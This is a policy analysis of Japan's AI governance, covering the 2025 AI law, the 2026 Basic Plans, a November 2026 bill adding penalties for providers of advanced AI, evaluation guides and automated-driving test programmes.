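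The law created an AI headquarters, led by the prime minister and including every minister, and required the government to write an AI Basic Plan. Article 16 requires the government to collect information, analyse cases in which AI has violated people's rights, and give companies guidance. Article 7 calls on companies to cooperate. One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026) observes that Article 7 is, in substance, the only one of the 28 articles addressed to companies, and that the law contains no penalties. Guidelines cover some of what the law leaves out, and older laws still apply to crimes, vehicles and medical devices.

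Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026) reports the views of the government's working group on Article 16 of the law. Some members said that voluntary information gathering worked in some areas but not in others. Another objection was that Article 16 covers violations that have already happened, so officials may be unable to demand a report about one that is only likely. That would exclude near misses, and reports of these have been very useful in aviation.

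### The plans of 2025 and 2026

The Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. It aimed to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world" through trustworthy AI. The second, adopted on 14 July 2026, responds to AI agents and to "physical AI", or AI that acts through machines such as robots and cars. Physical AI uses the same loop from sensors to action that the Fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan described ten years earlier.

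Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) lists risks that fit connected systems well, including "large-scale failures caused by chains of malfunctions" and uncertainty about who is responsible. It promises "responsible agile governance", which combines three kinds of response:

- Institutional: the government keeps reviewing laws and guidelines, including the AI law itself.
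- Technical: developers build controls into their systems, and evaluators test them against technical standards.
- Organisational: companies track incidents, train staff and make clear who is responsible for what.

The plan also promises more advice services for people harmed by AI, which may do more for *anshin* than technical standards will. But it encourages "trying first" and "perpetual beta" too. This approach is sensible for software that helps officials draft letters, because a person can correct a bad draft. It is more worrying for a care robot, which could drop a patient who may not have agreed to take part in a trial. Eiheiji's speed limit of 12 km/h is one way to learn from failures while keeping the possible harm small.

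The government also wants to avoid depending on any one company or country for AI. It therefore wants to be able to switch between models, including in the system it has introduced for 180,000 of its employees. This protects the service if a foreign supplier withdraws, but it also requires more testing. With four models and 50 uses, for example, there are 200 combinations to test, and each model update requires up to 50 new tests.

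### How much of Society 5.0 remains?

The Cabinet adopted the Seventh Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan in March 2026, for the five years from April. According to the OECD's entry, *7th Basic Plan for the Promotion of Science and Technology* (2026), the Sixth Plan emphasised Society 5.0 as a social vision, whereas the Seventh puts more weight on basic research, economic growth and economic security. The Seventh Plan still supports AI and robotics from research to use in society, and the Japan AI Safety Institute works under the plan's mandate.

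The technology of Society 5.0 has therefore remained more prominent in policy than the name. The change of purpose also affects what evaluators check. Under a plan about well-being, they ask whether residents get to the clinic, while under a plan about economic security they ask who supplied the cart's software and whether a foreign government could switch it off. A town needs both kinds of check, but officials with a limited budget may do only one.

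### The bill of November 2026

On 27 November 2026, a government panel presented the outline of a bill to amend the AI law. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that the bill would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks, and that the panel apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The working group's draft of 18 November explains the reasoning in more detail.

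| | Law of 2025 | Outline of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | All businesses that develop or use AI | Providers of advanced AI with a certain level of use in Japan, including foreign companies |
| Main duty | Cooperate with government measures | Take safety measures against specified serious risks |
| Reports | Voluntary | Required after serious harm or at the government's request |
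| Government powers | Inquiries, guidance and advice | Recommendations and binding orders |
| Penalties | None | For breaking reporting duties or orders |

The specified risks are misuse for cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive attacks, and unexpected behaviour that seriously disrupts society. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover all other risks. A company that builds a product on someone else's model would mostly rely on the provider to take the safety measures.

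The draft calls the penalties "indirect". If a provider fails to protect its model against misuse, the government first recommends a correction. If the provider ignores the recommendation, the government can order the correction, and the provider faces a penalty only if it disobeys the order. A careless company that corrects itself when ordered to would face no penalty, even if its carelessness had already caused harm, though it might still have to pay damages under other laws. Members of the working group had also raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct penalties.

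*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports planned fines of up to ¥100 million (about $628,000), prison terms of up to a year, and inspections of company premises. The government could also publicly name companies that disobey. For a company with a yearly revenue of ¥1 trillion, the maximum fine would be 0.01% of revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3% (¥30 billion) for general-purpose models. Being named might therefore deter a large provider more than the fine.

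The companies consulted disagreed about what to report, and when. Anthropic supported binding rules for the most advanced developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. Google asked the government not to impose duties before release, and to require reports mainly of incidents that caused serious damage in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer owned by SoftBank, warned that domestic suppliers would be at a disadvantage if the rules did not cover foreign ones.

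Google's proposal would reduce paperwork but exclude most near misses, probably including break-ins like the one at Australia's Medicare portal. The draft says the government must be able to gather information quickly when serious harm is likely, but the government can hardly request a report about a break-in it has not heard of. It is also unclear whether the duties would cover an agent that a provider uses only internally.

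The outline does not set the most important threshold, which is how capable a model must be to count as advanced. The EU presumes that general-purpose models pose systemic risk if their developers trained them with at least 10^25 calculations, while California's threshold for frontier models is 10^26. Members of the working group pointed out that developers will need fewer calculations to reach the same ability in future, so the law should also use measures of what models can do. The government plans to submit the bill to parliament in 2027, according to Faisal.

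### Does the bill abandon the earlier approach?

Under the bill, the government would no longer rely on advanced AI providers to cooperate voluntarily. The bill otherwise follows the earlier approach closely. The 2024 expert group had reserved legal rules for cases where voluntary action would not be enough, and the companies' refusal to help with inquiries is good evidence that this is one. The 2025 law also requires the government to review it and make changes if necessary. The new draft still says that regulating the development or use of AI as such would be inappropriate.

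The bill can even be seen as agile governance working as intended, since the government noticed that a measure was not working and proposed a stronger one about 14 months after the law fully took effect. A critic could answer that the refusals were predictable, and that waiting for evidence of failure leaves the public exposed. This criticism is more serious for the risks the bill addresses than for most others, because a later revision cannot undo the harm from a biological attack.

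For everyday AI, the government is mostly removing rules. Ziegler (2026), in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz*, reports plans to review more than 16,000 laws and regulations that could hinder the use of AI. Another government council is discussing obstacles to AI and automated driving and wants to finalise its recommendations around May 2027 (News On Japan, *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*). Some of these rules probably no longer protect anyone, but others may assume that a person is present to notice problems. Officials who delete those rules need to find out what will replace that person.

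### Guides for evaluating AI

Since the law has few technical requirements, much of Japan's assurance depends on guides and test programmes. The government founded the Japan AI Safety Institute in February 2024. Its evaluation guide, first published that September, lists ten topics:

- harmful output
- false information and manipulation
- fairness
- high-risk or unintended uses
- privacy
- security
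- explainability
- robustness
- data quality
- whether others can verify the system

The guide suggests questions and tests for each topic but sets no pass marks. A care home could use it to notice that a supplier has tested for insults but not for privacy, though it would not help the home decide whether one privacy failure in 1,000 conversations is acceptable. The lack of pass marks will matter more if the bill passes because, according to Faisal, the institute would then help judge whether a provider's safeguards are adequate. The second Basic Plan promises the institute more technical staff, but they will also need criteria. One of the institute's working groups is studying conformity assessment, which requires such criteria.

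AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* is more specific. NEDO, a public agency that funds industrial research, supported the guideline, and the first edition appeared in 2020. It connects three levels of quality. For the Eiheiji cart, quality in use would mean that the cart does not hit anything. External quality would mean that the recognition software detects obstacles reliably enough to prevent collisions. Internal quality covers what developers can check directly, such as whether the training data include every important kind of obstacle. The checks become stricter as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder for people to avoid.

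This gives developers a reason for each check, but it does not show which obstacles they have forgotten. AIST also helped develop the cart that failed to recognise the bicycle.

NICT, the national institute for communications research, is developing a platform for evaluating AI continuously, which suits models that change several times a year.

### People and machines as a team

The AI Safety Institute also works on human-machine teaming, which examines how well a person and a machine work together as a team. This is especially important in Japan, where many systems are meant to let fewer people do more work.

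Suppose a supervisor can help only one cart at a time, and each cart needs help for two minutes an hour, at random times. With three carts, two or more will need help at once about 0.3% of the time, or 12 seconds an hour. With 30 carts, this happens 26% of the time, so the team performs much worse even though each cart is as good as before. The calculation is optimistic, because a network failure or heavy snow could stop every cart at once. An operator who wants to save labour by adding carts therefore needs evidence about the supervisor's workload as well as the software.

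### Testing automated driving

Japan's work on automated driving is its most developed attempt to turn a general safety goal into a test. The SAKURA programme, which METI funds and the Japan Automobile Research Institute runs, builds test scenarios from data on real traffic. The aim is for an automated car to avoid every collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable by a competent and careful driver.

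Engineers need a model of that driver to decide what is preventable. Japanese experts contributed one to a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, adopted in 2020. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Deceleration then rises to about 7.6 metres per second squared over 0.6 seconds.

Suppose a car is travelling at 60 km/h when another car moves into its lane at 40 km/h. The gap closes at 5.6 metres per second. It shrinks by 6.4 metres before the model driver starts to brake, by 2.9 metres while the braking builds up, and by another 0.7 metres until the two speeds match. The driver therefore needs a gap of about 10 metres. An automated car has to avoid the collision if the other car cuts in 15 metres ahead, but a collision at five metres would not count as a failure because even the model driver would crash.

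This gives regulators a definite answer for each scenario, which the new global regulation on automated driving does not. However, the model driver may be too low a standard for a machine that can react faster than a person. The answers also cover only the scenarios included. A scenario in which a child steps out from behind a van needs a different model, because a careful driver would have slowed down before seeing the child.

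The scenarios also assume that the car detects the other vehicle. A second programme, the Driving Intelligence Validation Platform (DIVP), led by the Kanagawa Institute of Technology, addresses this assumption by simulating how light, radar waves and laser beams travel, reflect and reach the sensors. Its researchers compare the results with real measurements. A developer can then test whether low sun or rain hides a vehicle from the camera. This makes simulated miles better evidence, but only for the weather and materials that the researchers have modelled correctly.

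### Adoption and trust

In a survey published by Japan's communications ministry in 2025, 26.7% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 68.8% in the United States and 81.2% in China. Japan's share had risen from 9.1% a year earlier, but the second Basic Plan says that the country's gap with other growing countries, in both use and private investment, had widened by 2025.

Trust was also low. In a 17-country survey by the University of Queensland and KPMG, published in 2023, only 13% of respondents in Japan thought existing laws were enough to make AI safe to use, and 77% thought AI needed regulation.

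When the communications ministry asked people why they did not use generative AI, the most common answers were that they did not need it and that they did not know how to use it, with about 40% giving each. Better assurance would not change either answer, although the government came close to blaming distrust for the low use when it argued for the AI law. Assurance could matter more for care robots and driverless buses, where a mistake can injure somebody, but a survey about chatbots provides little evidence about those. These surveys also came before the law was fully in force, so we cannot tell from them whether it has made people more confident.

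### Who has to prove what

Japan, the European Union, Britain and Singapore all have product laws for cars and medical devices. The table compares only their general rules and schemes for AI.

| | Who | Has to show what | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, current law | AI businesses | Nothing specific, but they must cooperate | The government | When it asks |
| Japan, November outline | Providers of advanced AI | That they have taken measures against specified serious risks | The government, with help from the AI Safety Institute | After serious harm or when it asks |
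| European Union | Providers of high-risk systems | That the system meets the AI Act's requirements | Themselves or a notified body, and authorities on request | Before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Britain | Suppliers whose customers ask for assurance | Whatever the contract requires | The customer | Usually before purchase |
| Singapore | Companies that volunteer for testing | How their application performs | Themselves and their customers | Before or during use |

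A company that sells CV-sorting software will have to assess it before selling it in the EU. In Britain and Singapore, employers can demand test results before buying the software, but they don't have to. Japan's new bill would not affect the company, because the bill does not cover unfair hiring. A rejected applicant in Japan would have to rely on employment law, and would first have to find out that software had made the decision.
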